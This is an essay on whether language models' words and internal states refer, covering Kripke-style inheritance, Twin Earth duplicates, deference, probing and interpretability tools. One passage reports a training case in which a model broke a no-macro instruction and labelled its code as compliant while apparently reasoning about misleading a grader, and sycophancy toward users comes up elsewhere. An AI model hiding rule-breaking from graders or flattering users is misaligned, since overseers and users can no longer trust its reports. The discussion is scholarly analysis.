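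The same question arises for any name shared by two things. The training text uses "Paris" for a city in France and for one in Texas, so something has to determine which of the word's two histories counts in a given sentence. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, accepts that a model's words can inherit reference, but objects that this doesn't explain how the inherited reference guides what the model does. On Rhee's account, a word has a referential profile, which is the whole pattern of descriptions, inferences, corrections and social uses through which people converge on the same thing. Training turns the traces of this pattern in text into relations among the model's numbers, and the surrounding words then activate the relevant part. Rhee calls the result derivative reference, because it still comes from what people did with the words.

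### Which words have a suitable history

Names and paradigm terms are only part of a language. Baggio and Murphy argue that the history of words such as "democracy", "love" or "mathematics" leads back to concepts, not to things in the world. Indexicals such as "here" and "us" raise a different problem, because a language model isn't anywhere in particular and it isn't clear who its "us" would include.

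Externalists can agree that "here" doesn't inherit its reference from human text. Speakers don't pass its reference down a chain, so Kripke's theory doesn't cover people's use of it either. In a model's output, "here" can sometimes get its reference from the words around it, as in "Lisbon is hilly, and people here walk a lot", and elsewhere it may have none. "Democracy" is more open to dispute, since Koch's argument is meant to cover some social kinds. These cases don't affect "Peano" or "water", and Baggio and Murphy say that Mandelkern and Linzen's claim is valid if it applies only to words of that sort.

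Baggio and Murphy's more radical objection is that words don't refer at all, and that only people do, by using words with certain intentions and against the background of their own models of the world. In one of their examples, John and James are hunting each other. We can say that John chased James athletically but not skilfully, and that James chased John skilfully but not athletically. They argue that no single event could be both skilful and unskilful, so the sentences must reflect how people think and not just what happened. An externalist could answer that there were two chases, one by each man.

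They still want to check what a model writes about electrons, so they suggest saying that its text is *about* electrons, because the same text would be about electrons if a person had written it. That may be all we need for fact-checking. It also makes the disagreement with Mandelkern and Linzen smaller than it first seemed, because both sides can now look up where Peano taught and say that the model got it wrong.

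### Copied meanings and invented names

Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, examine the idea that a language model only passes meaning on, as a library or a printing press does. If a page about Shakespeare blows into a faulty photocopier, which copies it by accident, the name on the copy still refers to Shakespeare. They call meaning passed on in this way derivative. They use *bibliotechnism* for the view that models are tools for transmitting what people have already written, and have no beliefs, desires or intentions. On this view, a model's words can have only derivative meaning.

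However, models often write sentences that nobody has written before, so there is no original sentence to copy, and copying single words isn't enough to make a sentence meaningful. Suppose a program picks words at random from a library and prints "Shakespeare was born in 1564". Lederman and Mahowald think that each word keeps its meaning but that the sentence as a whole means nothing, just as it would if wind had blown sand into its shape. Now suppose a different program takes that sentence from a biography and replaces "Shakespeare" with "Plato". The new sentence is false, so it must mean something. It has a meaning because the second program, unlike the first, reliably preserves the structure of the original.

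They argue that language models preserve something similar, which they call intelligibility. A string of words is intelligible if someone could understand it by the conventions of the language. Models produce intelligible text because they learn from intelligible text, and would produce gibberish if they learned from gibberish. A new sentence can therefore inherit from old texts the meanings of its words and whatever joins them into a sentence.

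Names that a model invents are harder to explain by inheritance. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a real historical figure, make up a new name for that person and give some facts. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who served on the Committee of Public Safety in the French Revolution, grew paranoid and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but if nobody had used it for him before, it can't have inherited that reference. In another example, a model draws a new picture out of typed characters, names its parts and then uses the names to describe it. Nobody could have referred to those parts earlier, because the picture didn't exist.

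A bibliotechnist has to find some human intention that gives these names their reference. Lederman and Mahowald consider four candidates:

- The people who rated the model's answers had intentions, but a model could probably do the task without that stage of training.
- The developers had intentions too. The maker of a thermometer intends its readings to stand for temperatures, including ones nobody has thought of. But another team might build the same model just to measure how probable sentences are, and it would be odd if only the chatbot's names referred.
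- The user intended the new name to refer to someone. But a program that types words at random could, by a fluke, have produced the same request.
- The reader can take the name to refer to Robespierre, as Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever's theory allows. Lederman and Mahowald find this the most promising answer, but they worry that it finds meaning in too many places. If a species of frog evolved to croak something like "rain" on nights before rain, an English speaker could learn about the weather from it, but the frog wouldn't be using an English word.

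If models had intentions of their own, the puzzle would disappear, because the model could have decided to call Robespierre "Marion Starlight". Interpretationists may accept that models have intentions, since they think a system has beliefs and intentions if attributing them to it explains its behaviour well enough.

There may be a simpler answer for Marion Starlight. Kripke allowed people to introduce a name by description as well as by pointing, and Koch thinks a model could do this too. The words in the description have ordinary histories, so the new name could refer to whoever fits it. But Louis de Saint-Just also served on the Committee and went to the guillotine with Robespierre. If the name still refers to Robespierre, either the details of the description rule out Saint-Just or something else does, such as the reader's best guess or whatever in the model led it to those facts.

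Grindrod thinks that failing the conditions for having thoughts doesn't make a model's output meaningless. People who use a language rely on a system that already exists, and a model can too. Evans distinguished the producers of a naming practice, who know the person or thing, from consumers, who pick the name up from others. On the version of this view that Grindrod discusses, a model can use a name meaningfully but can't be a producer. This version fits "Peano" well, but it would seem to rule out "Marion Starlight".

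### Two models with the same weights

Suppose that by 1750 people on Earth and Twin Earth have written exactly the same books, letter for letter. (With later books this would be impossible, because the chemistry would differ.) On each planet, someone trains a model on all of that planet's books, using the same program, the same starting weights and the same order of passages. Let T be the training procedure, D the text and s the starting weights. The final weights are:

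W(Earth) = T(D(Earth), s)

W(Twin Earth) = T(D(Twin Earth), s)

The two texts are the same string of letters, so if the models start with the same weights and the training procedure is deterministic, they end with the same weights. They then compute the same probabilities for every prompt, which makes them computational duplicates. Such duplicates are easier to imagine than two matching people, because anyone with the right file can copy a model exactly.

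Baggio and Murphy mention a model that learns only from photographs of ant trails that happen to spell out English sentences. They think it obvious that its fluency would have no philosophical significance, and they offer this as a challenge to Mandelkern and Linzen. But Mandelkern and Linzen can agree, because nobody ever used the trails to refer to anything. If the trails spelled out the same books, and the developers copied the letters into a text file before training, this third model would have the same weights as the other two. What its word "water" refers to depends on what gives words their reference:

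| What gives a word its reference | Earth model | Twin Earth model | Ant-trail model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system's own contact with things | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| The word's history, which training preserves | H₂O | XYZ | Nothing |
| How a reader on Earth understands it | H₂O | H₂O | H₂O |
| How a reader on Twin Earth understands it | XYZ | XYZ | XYZ |

Putnam's remarks about the machine give the first row. Bender and Koller would also say that none of the models has learned what "water" means, though they think readers will supply a meaning. Mandelkern and Linzen's suggestion and Koch's argument both give the second row. Lederman and Mahowald's account of derivative meaning does too, except that for simplicity they speak of reference only for names. Ostertag would accept the second row only if models can have the right intentions or training can pass on reference without them.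 Even then, he would add, the history explains why the Earth model's word refers to H₂O rather than XYZ, but not why it refers to H₂O rather than oxygen.

Baggio and Murphy would say that none of the words refers. Their suggestion about aboutness gives no clear answer here, because it depends on what a person would have been writing about, and they reject the externalist view of that. Rhee's profiles can help a model keep the two cities called Paris apart, but they don't separate the twins, because what training stored in the weights is the same in all three models and only history can distinguish H₂O from XYZ.

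The second row implies that if a technician replaced the Earth model's file with the one from Twin Earth, "water" on the screen would now refer to XYZ, though no test could detect the change. This is odd, but an externalist can accept it, just as we accept that a perfect forgery of a quarter is still a forgery. It is also less odd in practice, because when someone on Earth asks the new model whether water is wet, "water" in the answer may take its reference from the user's word.

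A model trained on a mixture of the two planets' books is a harder case for inheritance. If half of the books came from each planet, the weights would again be the same, but the history of "water" would lead equally to both liquids. We can trace a word on a photocopy to one original, but training combines all the occurrences of a word in the same weights, so the model's word may have no single original. On Evans's theory, "water" would have no main source. Putnam's remark about jade suggests that the word might apply to both liquids, though nobody on either planet used it that way.

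If two communities used "arthritis" slightly differently and both put their writing online, a language model could learn from both, much as if its training data mixed books from Earth and Twin Earth. Unlike Alf, who grew up in only one of the communities, the model would have inherited the word from both.

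## Whether a language model can defer to the community it learned from

Alf learned the word "arthritis" from the people around him, and he defers to them about what it applies to. A language model also learns its words from people, but philosophers disagree about whether it can defer to anyone and whether it needs to.

If Dummett was right that belonging to a community is enough, it matters what belonging involves. A model's words come from the community's writing, it easily has the minimum competence that the orangutan drinker lacked, and people hold its sentences to the community's standards when they call one of them false. These facts don't show that the model belongs, because they are also true of an encyclopedia, which nobody considers a member of the community.

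### Which kind of bat

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue as follows:

1. What an expression literally means on an occasion depends on the intentions and other attitudes of whoever produces it.
2. Language models lack attitudes of the right kind.
3. So their outputs have no literal meaning.

Suppose Sita says, "A bat is stuck in the window," believing she has seen an animal. Everyone else can see that it is a baseball bat and assumes she means a baseball bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to say that Sita's statement was false. If so, her intention determined which kind of bat she was talking about, even though her listeners had good reason to interpret her differently.

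The problem extends beyond ambiguous words. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canadian English but can be about a car in British English. The same sounds could belong to infinitely many possible languages, so something has to determine which one a speaker is using. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think this again depends on the speaker's intentions, within the limits set by the community's conventions.

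Such an intention needn't be conscious. Sita has separate concepts of the animal and the equipment, and she intends the animal if a thought containing her concept of the animal leads her to speak.

In support of the second premise, they point out that a model breaks text into tokens according to how often strings of letters occur, and that the token for "bat" gets the same number in either sense. A network of the same design could also process proteins or brain scans, and they see nothing in a language model's numbers to indicate that the numbers encode language. Finally, training only improves the model's predictions, so they say that if it intends anything, it intends to predict the next token.

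The point about tokens is weak, because the model later adjusts the numbers for "bat" to the surrounding words, as it does with "bank". Hattiangadi and Schoubye therefore need to show that the adjusted numbers don't amount to two concepts. The other points are relevant but don't prove this. In the newsletter essay *Denotation Without Answerability*, anotherpanacea objects that a description of neurons firing doesn't mention intentions either, yet people have them.

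Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a chatbot's text seems meaningful because readers pretend a competent speaker wrote it, and they call the result ersatz meaning. If you ask a chatbot whether any mammals can fly, it may answer that a bat is a mammal and can fly. On their view, there is no fact about whether "bat" here means the animal or the sports equipment, and you choose the animal because that makes the answer relevant and informative. This is hard to accept, since only the animal is a mammal. They can reply that "mammal" has no meaning there either, but this reply depends on their general claim about possible languages, because Sita's case concerns only words with more than one established meaning.

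### Two kinds of deference

An externalist can answer that a model borrows its meanings from the community it learned from. Hattiangadi and Schoubye distinguish two accounts of what borrowing requires. On the first, which they call weak deference and attribute to Mandelkern and Linzen, a word has its conventional meaning if the user acquired it by interacting with a community that has a history of using it that way. Kripke's account adds that the borrower must *intend* to keep the reference. Someone who lacks this intention gives the word a new reference or none. If Kripke is right, deference requires an intention, so it can't be a substitute for having intentions.

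They do describe a speaker who doesn't know which meaning she is passing on. Sita overhears the sentence about the bat, can't tell which kind the speaker meant, and later reports, "Someone said that a bat is stuck in the window." Her word means whatever the first speaker meant. Sita defers to one particular speaker, while a model's "bat" comes from a great many writers who meant different things by it, so her case may not support the suggestion that a model is always in her position.

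Mandelkern and Linzen thought that any intention Kripke requires must be very slight, no more than a general intention to be part of a linguistic community, and they saw no clear argument that a model can't have one. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that an intention this general wouldn't determine which of the two kinds of bat a speaker means. They also think that even a slight intention involves a concept. When Luke reads about Peano, he acquires a concept that later leads him to use the name. If he gave the name to a pet aardvark, he would need a second concept. They think a model has neither concept.

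Ostertag also reads Kripke as requiring an intention, and notes that Kripke carefully avoided causal vocabulary when describing how speakers pass names on. Koch points out, however, that the requirement applies when someone *learns* a name. People mostly use names without thinking, so afterwards it should be enough that they don't intend to use the name differently. A model with no intentions automatically meets this second condition. It needs a substitute only for the intention required when learning a name, and Koch thinks its training provides one.

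In a later paper, *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, Koch explains why a substitute is acceptable. People can depart from established usage, so whether they continue it depends on what they intend. A model lacks this freedom because its developers designed it to continue the usage in its training text.

This answers the worry about aardvarks, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye also doubt that a model uses words at all. They accept that a photocopier produces meaningful pages despite having no intentions, because it preserves the meaning of the original. So they and Koch mainly disagree about whether training also preserves meaning.

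### Doing without the model's intentions

Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, tries to avoid the question of deference by using J. L. Austin's notion of a phatic act, roughly, uttering words as words of a language. Green can say "Mbwa anabweka" while attending to its grammar but not knowing what it means, and "mbwa" will still refer to dogs, because that is what the word means in Swahili. Since language models are sensitive to grammar, Green concludes that their words have their usual meanings.

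Koch objects that phatic acts also require intentions. Someone whose cough happens to sound like "go" hasn't said the word "go", even if they speak perfect English. That is true, but Green could use Koch's own answer and say that a model's design takes the place of this intention too. Green's account would then depend on the same claim about design as Koch's, and would lose the advantage Green saw in it.

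In *Is LLM Meaning an Illusion?*, Pepp distinguishes two sources of linguistic meaning: the beliefs and intentions of the people using the words, and the language they use, which gives words meanings whatever the users have in mind. Pepp holds that human language has meaning from both sources and a model's output only from the second, so the output's meaning is different from ours but not an illusion. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would ask what makes the model's language English. Pepp can't appeal to the model's intentions, but she could appeal to where the model got the words. Hattiangadi and Schoubye count her paper *Reference without intentions in large language models* (2025) among those that compare a model's derived meaning to a photocopy's.

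In *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, Wheeler (2025) looks for the missing intentions in the people who built the system. He and his son are both called Samuel and share an email account. When a bank's computer sends a message for "Samuel", the name refers to only one of them, though nobody at the bank has either in mind. He attributes this to an intention that the bank and its customers share.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye use a similar example against a main-source theory like Evans's. On that theory, if most of a model's text about people called Muhammad concerns the boxer, a chatbot telling another Muhammad his credit score would be talking about the boxer. Wheeler's example suggests that the purpose of the message could settle which Muhammad it is about.

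Wheeler rejects Koch's view that training connects a model to chains of earlier speakers. He thinks training uses people's posts only as data about which words tend to follow which, much as someone might count the occurrences of "and" in a philosophy book. His evidence includes ChatGPT's account of how it works, which is weak support because the model generated that text too. He argues instead that the outputs can be true or false because the designers meant the system to give true answers and succeeded, just as a thermostat that displays 70.3°F displays a truth without intending anything. On his view, a "swamp-LLM", an accidental duplicate that nobody designed or trained, would not produce truths.

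Design explains why a chatbot's false answer is a failure and not just an odd string of letters better than it explains what particular names refer to. Wheeler thinks ChatGPT treats names more or less as descriptions, which brings back the problem Kripke raised. If most posts said that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, the description associated with "Peano" might fit Gödel better, so "Peano" in the output could refer to Gödel.

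Interpretationists can still attribute intentions to the model. If you ask the chatbot which kind of bat it meant, it will say the animal, and its next few sentences may well be about wings and echoes. If the simplest way to predict these responses is to say that it meant the animal, an interpretationist can accept that it did. Hattiangadi and Schoubye require a particular kind of inner cause, so the same behaviour wouldn't convince them.

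### Burge's patient with a model in his place

Suppose developers in each of Burge's two communities train a model on patients' letters. The two sets of letters are identical and never mention thighs, so the two models, like the ones from Earth and Twin Earth, can end up with the same weights. Each model then tells a user, "The pain in your thigh is arthritis."

If training gives the word its community's meaning, the sentence is false in the community that uses "arthritis" only for the joints and can be true in the other. Each model only partly understands the word, or at least only partly matches its community's usage, and other people's usage determines the rest of the word's meaning. This is Burge's result for words, but to get his result for beliefs, we would also need a reason to think that the model believes what it writes.

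In an argument that would apply here, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine a community that speaks English*, a language with the grammar of English but wildly different meanings. If its texts had the same statistical patterns as ours, a model trained on them would have the same weights and outputs as one trained on ours. They conclude that models aren't causally sensitive to whether people could understand the text, so training doesn't preserve meaning the way a photocopier does.

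But Alf would fail this kind of test too, since he would say the same things whichever meaning his neighbours gave the word. Externalists still think his word has his community's meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can reply that Alf, unlike the model, intends to use the word as his neighbours do. That may be right, but then their case against models depends on this claim about intentions, and the test adds nothing to it.

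### Accepting a correction

A chatbot can respond to a correction much as Alf did. If you tell it that arthritis affects only the joints, it may apologise and suggest a pulled muscle. But chatbots are prone to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user, so the chatbot might apologise just as readily if you told it that arthritis affects only the skin. An experiment on deference therefore has to include false corrections as well as true ones.

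| True correction | False correction | What the pattern suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts | Accepts | It yields to the current user. |
| Rejects | Rejects | It sticks to what it wrote. |
| Accepts | Rejects | It follows the community's usage, or already had the right usage stored. |
| Rejects | Accepts | It responds to something other than whether the correction is right. |

The third pattern looks most like deference, but we would also expect it from a model that learned the correct usage in training and simply made a mistake. To rule this out, an experimenter would need words that the model misuses because it never learned the correct usage. With no stored knowledge to check the correction against, the model would have to rely on who was correcting it and what evidence they gave. Alf believed a doctor, and might not have believed a stranger. So the experimenter should also vary the source,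 for example by attributing the same correction to a medical dictionary in one version and to a horoscope in another.

Even a model that passed this test would differ from Alf, who will remember what the doctor told him. An ordinary chat doesn't change a model's weights, and Koch infers that any reference a model picks up from a user stays within that chat. The next patient may therefore get the same wrong answer. Lasting correction comes from further training, which shifts the weights towards the words that people wrote. In that sense, the community corrects a model almost constantly during training, but the training program changes the weights whether or not anything in the model accepts the correction.

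How much such experiments matter depends on what reference requires. If Cappelen and Deutsch are right that someone who takes correction only from a guru can still complain about their arthritis, then a model could give in to every user and still use "arthritis" with its ordinary meaning, though its sycophancy would make it a poor source of medical advice. The results matter more to someone who thinks that reference requires deference and that a disposition to accept the right corrections is enough for deference.

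### When a word changes after training

In McKinsey's example, rheumatologists vote to widen the definition of "arthritis" while a man is asleep. Suppose they vote just after a model's training ends, and everyone soon adopts the wider definition. The model's weights haven't changed, so it keeps writing "Arthritis affects only the joints," which is true under the old definition but false under the new one.

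| What gives the model's word its meaning | Meaning after the change | Is the sentence true? |
|---|---|---|
| Usage in the training text, as Koch holds | Old | Yes |
| The language in use, as Pepp holds | Old or new, depending on whether that is the language of the training text or of today's users | Depends on which |
| The designers' aim of giving users true answers, as Wheeler holds | Probably new | Probably not |
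| Nothing, as Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold | None, though readers will supply the new one | Neither true nor false |

On Koch's view, the model is like the man who has just woken up. Evans's view, which allows a name's reference to change as the main source of people's information changes, gives the same answer, because the information in the model's weights still comes from the old usage. Koch also mentions futurism, the view that a name's reference can depend partly on what happens later. If that applied to "arthritis" too, the vote might affect the meaning of sentences the model wrote the day before.

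The man will soon hear other people use the word and adjust, but the model's weights will stay the same while it is in use. The model can still pick up the new usage from a user's message or a web page in the chat, so on Koch's account its word could have the old meaning in one chat and the new meaning in another.

Wheeler's verdict is natural for a patient who wants advice, because the answer is out of date and therefore wrong. Koch can say instead that the sentence is true in the old sense but will mislead anyone who reads it in the new sense, as an old medical textbook might.

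Training a new model wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. Its training text would include decades of writing that used the old sense and perhaps a few months that used the new one, so the old usage could still be the main source of its information about arthritis. Someone who defers to living doctors can adopt the new meaning as soon as they hear about the vote.

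## What a language model's internal states are about

A chatbot's word "arthritis" could refer to arthritis without anything inside the model being about arthritis. Grindrod accepts that a model's words are meaningful but doesn't find it plausible that the model is itself a source of mental content. To judge that claim, we have to look at the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a text. Unlike the weights, the activations change with every token.

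### A board inside a list of moves

Researchers often look for a representation by training a probe, a small program that predicts some property from a model's activations. To find out whether an image network represents cats, for example, they record its activations for pictures with and without cats, and train the probe to tell the two sets apart. If the probe also classifies new pictures correctly, the activations carry information about cats. But correlations are easy to find, as Chalmers (2025) points out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, so researchers also alter the activations until the probe's output changes, then check whether the model's behaviour changes to match.

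The best-known example is an experiment with a board game that Kenneth Li and colleagues published in 2023. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white pieces on a 64-square board. A move flips any line of the opponent's pieces that it traps, so a list of moves doesn't directly show which colour is on each square. The researchers trained a small language model to predict the next move in 20 million games that a program had generated by choosing legal moves at random. Each move was one of 60 tokens, and the model never received the rules or a picture of the board. After training, only 0.01% of the moves it predicted were illegal.

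Li and colleagues then trained probes to work out from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. The best probes misclassified 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% when the model's weights were random. They also altered the activations so that a probe's output changed for one square. Judged by the legal moves on the changed board, the model's predictions contained an average of 2.68 errors without the alteration and 0.12 with it.

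So the model contains a vehicle, an internal state that could carry content, and this state helps cause the model's predictions. Its content is harder to identify. The moves so far determine the position, so there is a black piece on e4 exactly when the list of moves is one that puts a black piece there. A probe that detects one therefore detects the other, and the state could be about the list instead of the board. It could also be about which tokens are likely to come next.

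Two details support the view that the model's internal state is about the board. Some of the interventions produced a board that no legal game could reach, so there was no list of legal moves for the state to be about. The model still predicted the right moves for that board, with 0.06 errors on average instead of 2.59. The probes also recover pieces that don't affect the next move, which a summary of likely next tokens wouldn't include.

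However, a program generated the games without a physical board. It kept track of positions in its memory, and perhaps the model's states are about that memory, much as an envatted brain's word "vat" may be about part of a simulation. Or suppose the tokens had come from a factory whose valves open and close by rules that exactly match those of Othello. The model would have had the same weights, and every probe and intervention would have given the same result, but nobody would say that its states were about black pieces.

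Even the division into black and white was the researchers' idea. Li and colleagues used linear probes, which compute weighted sums of the activations, to detect colours, and the probes got more than 20% of the squares wrong. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that linear probes work well for detecting whether a piece belongs to the player about to move. A probe can detect only the categories researchers train it to detect, and these may not be the best ones for describing the model.

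### The bridge and the feature

Newer methods don't require researchers to choose the property in advance. One such method uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a model's activations as a combination of a few items, called features, from a very long list. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic applied this method to the company's model Claude 3 Sonnet. Their largest list had 34 million features, of which only about 100 were active at a time. One feature seemed to stand for the Golden Gate Bridge.

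In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) discuss what it would take for this feature to represent the bridge and not merely correlate with it:

- **Sensitivity:** the feature should become active for many different descriptions of the bridge. It does so in several languages, and also for pictures.
- **Specificity:** only the bridge should activate it strongly. Other bridges activate it too, but more weakly.
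- **Causal role:** the model should use the feature to produce its behaviour. When the researchers held the feature at ten times its normal maximum, Claude answered a question about its physical form by claiming to be the Golden Gate Bridge.
- **Function:** there should be a difference between applying the feature correctly and incorrectly. On one view, the feature must have the function of representing the bridge, which it could acquire in training.

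The first three tests look only at the model's internals, inputs and outputs, so they can't distinguish the Golden Gate Bridge from a perfect replica. A picture of the replica would activate the feature just as strongly. The causal test also pushes the feature far beyond its usual range, so the test shows what the feature can do but is weaker evidence of what it normally does.

A feature can pass a causal test without representing the thing researchers name it after. Chalmers mentions a feature for sycophancy, which is active when the model flatters the user. A person can be sycophantic without thinking about sycophancy, or even having the concept, and the same may be true of the model. The feature might help make the model flatter people without representing sycophancy, as adrenaline helps make people run without representing running.

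Researchers continue to improve their methods for finding vehicles. For example, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe in *Circuits Updates* an improved Jacobian lens, a tool for reading out concepts from a model's intermediate layers. The new version detects the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably, mostly because it discards the groups of activations that give poor readings. But reading the word "bridge" more clearly from a state doesn't settle what makes that state about a bridge.

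### The Vector Grounding Problem

Harnad raised a similar question about older AI systems in 1990. He compared their situation to that of someone trying to learn Chinese from only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every definition would lead to more Chinese words, and the learner would never find out what any of them refers to. He called this the symbol grounding problem. Language models compute with vectors, which are lists of numbers, instead of symbols. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that the same problem arises for these models. They ask how a model's vectors could be about anything in themselves, and not just because people interpret them. They leave aside whether models have minds or understand anything.

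"Grounding" can also mean linking a word to sights and movements, to other words, to a store of knowledge, or to what the other person in a conversation has in mind. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that none of these links explains how a representation connects with the thing it represents. Cojocariu (2026) agrees with them that only this connection matters here, and argues in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'* that the grounding problem remains unsolved.

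In a later blog post of the same name, Coelho Mollo and Millière give two conditions for it, which combine ideas from Dretske and Millikan:

1. The state carries information about something in the world, perhaps through a long and indirect chain.
2. Evolution, learning or training selected the state because carrying this information helped the system to persist or reproduce.

Text can satisfy the first condition. People write about rainstorms partly because they have been in them, so the text carries information about rainstorms, and a model that learns from the text can carry that information too. The second condition is harder to satisfy, and whether a model satisfies it depends on how developers trained it.

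### What training selects for

Suppose a model has a state, R, that is active when a text is about rain. Training on text alone preserves R because R helps the model predict words such as "umbrella". But if people often wrote that rain falls upward, the model would do better to predict that claim, even though it is false. R's function might therefore be to track what people write about rain rather than rain itself. Coelho Mollo and Millière claim only tentatively that learning to predict text can be enough to give a model states about the world, and they think this is most plausible in formal domains such as board games. In Othello, the position determines which moves are legal, so tracking the position is a good way to predict legal moves.

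Their main argument is about later training, in which developers reward a chatbot for being helpful, harmless and accurate. Whether an answer is accurate depends on the world. If R survives this training because it helps the model give accurate answers about rain, R has the function of carrying information about rain.

Human raters, however, reward answers they *think* are accurate. If every rater believed that Peano taught in Bologna, training would reward the model for writing that he did. It would then favor a state that tracked the raters' opinions over one that tracked the facts about Peano. Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that raters often check the facts, so the facts help explain why training kept a state. But the raters' opinions help explain it too, and choosing between them is like choosing whether the frog's state means *food* or *something small, dark and moving*.

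Schüle (2024) makes a different objection in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*. He argues that this later training doesn't significantly change a model's internal representations, and points out that earlier GPT models handled meaning in a similar way without it. That wouldn't refute Coelho Mollo and Millière by itself, because selection can preserve things as well as change them, as natural selection has kept hearts pumping for millions of years. Whether R gains a new function depends on whether training would have altered R if R had led to worse answers. If the training never affected R, then R's survival gives it no new function.

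Training on tasks with an automatic check, such as whether a program runs, depends less on anyone's opinion, but a model can also learn about the check. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from the training of Claude Mythos Preview. The model had instructions not to use macros, but it used one and added a label to its code stating that it hadn't. A tool for reading its activations suggested that it was reasoning about how to mislead a grader. If training rewards tricks like this, it selects states that track the grader instead of the task.

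Training a model on pictures doesn't automatically help with grounding. A model that learns which patterns of pixels go with which captions may have states about pixels and captions, just as one that learns from text may have states about text. Attaching a finished language model to a robot, so that the model's words become commands for a separate controller, doesn't help either. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that neither images nor a body is necessary or sufficient for grounding.

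They see more promise in models such as Google's Gemini Robotics, which learn from images, language, the robot's posture and records of its movements together. Some states in these models persist because they help the robot choose actions that change the world in the right way. Since the robot has to move the cup, it is easier to say that a state is about a cup and not just about the word "cup", but no easier to say whether the state is about cups or about anything with a graspable handle.

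Wojciech Kryszak, a reader of the blog post, objected that engineers also tune the simplest automatic controllers until their internal states guide them successfully, and asked why a language model should be any different. One answer is that it isn't, and that the controller's internal states also have content, though it is very simple. Chalmers similarly thinks that thermostats plausibly represent the temperature and have the goal of changing it, even if they don't have beliefs and desires in the ordinary sense.

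### Whether relations among states are enough

In *Meaning without Reference in Large Language Models* (2022), Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue that a model's states can have meaning without a connection to the world, because meaning comes from conceptual role. On this view, we have to examine how the states relate to one another to determine what they mean. We can't determine it from the model's training data or from what its training rewarded.

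This is almost the opposite of what Coelho Mollo and Millière recommend. If the Othello model had learned from the factory's valves, its states would have had the same conceptual roles, and so the same meanings in Piantadosi and Hill's sense. Their title suggests they could accept this, because they are not trying to explain reference. Their view could explain how a model uses "unicorn" sensibly. But it leaves open whether a state is about pieces or valves, and we need to know that to tell whether the model has made a mistake.

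Rhee thinks the two approaches depend on each other, because a model can inherit reference only through the relations among words. If that's right, Piantadosi and Hill describe the form in which the model stores what it has learned, and Coelho Mollo and Millière explain why what it has learned is about anything.

### Reading a model's beliefs

We can know which concepts are active in a model without knowing what it believes. Chalmers points out that the concepts *kill* and *humans* could both be active whether the model represented "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". It also matters whether the model has a proposition as a goal or only as a belief. He therefore calls for *propositional interpretability*, explaining a system in terms of its attitudes to whole propositions. His long-term aim is a thought log, a running list of the model's most important goals, judgments and degrees of confidence.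 A chess program's log might include the judgment, held with 80% confidence, that a certain queen move will win.

A neural network's lasting beliefs would be in its weights, and its passing judgments in its activations. One way to study the weights is to edit them. Kevin Meng and colleagues altered a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edit looked like a change of belief in that the model also advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower. But when other researchers asked the altered model to complete a sentence about a tower in Rome, it didn't name the Eiffel Tower. Someone who believed the tower was in Rome would presumably make the connection in both directions.

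Externalism creates a problem even for a perfect method. Let C be all the computational facts about a model, including its weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, and let E be the relevant facts about its surroundings. If externalists are right, the correct thought log depends on both:

log = F(C, E)

A tool that takes only C as input must produce the same log for any two models that match in C. The Earth and Twin Earth models match in C, since even their training texts were the same strings of letters. If one model has beliefs about water and the other about XYZ, no such tool can correctly report both models' beliefs in terms that distinguish the two liquids.

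Chalmers suggests three ways round this. The tool could also receive facts about the surroundings. It could report only narrow content, which he thinks all mental states have. Or it could combine the two, using facts about the surroundings where they are available and descriptions such as "the clear liquid around here" where they are not. He thinks these descriptions usually explain a system's behaviour almost as well.

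A log of a model's internal states seems to be enough for predicting what the model will do next, but not for every purpose. Suppose the log shows that a model has the goal of deleting "the test database". An engineer can predict that the model will send a delete command. But if someone has connected the live database under that name, the engineer has to check the connection to find out what the command will delete.

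### Translating activations into text

A natural language autoencoder, the tool that Anthropic used on the model with the macro, comes closer to a thought log than a probe does because it produces ordinary sentences. It consists of two modified copies of the model that researchers want to understand. The first, the verbalizer, turns a vector of activations, h, into a short text. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the text and tries to recover the vector. Training adjusts both to make this quantity small, on average:

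‖h − reconstructor(verbalizer(h))‖²

If the text leaves out something important about h, the reconstructor will do badly. The tools that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

This formula doesn't require the text to mean what it seems to mean, since the two copies could develop a private code. The researchers tested for this by paraphrasing the texts, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. The reconstructor did only slightly worse on the altered texts, so it was probably relying on the texts' ordinary meaning.

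The researchers also tested whether the texts describe something that affects the model's behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 was about to finish a couplet with "rabbit", and the verbalizer's text mentioned rabbits before the word appeared. The researchers changed the rabbits in the text to mice, along with related words, turned both versions back into vectors and added the difference to the model's activations. When the addition was strong enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and its most common endings were "mouse" and "house". The change worked about half the time, and some of the poems made little sense.

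The texts often contain false details. Given a passage about a historical dynasty, the verbalizer may claim that it mentions a king it doesn't. Claims about the general theme are more reliable, as are claims that the verbalizer repeats over several tokens. Researchers can check claims about the passage by reading it, but they can't check claims about the model's beliefs in the same way because, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge, those beliefs aren't observable.

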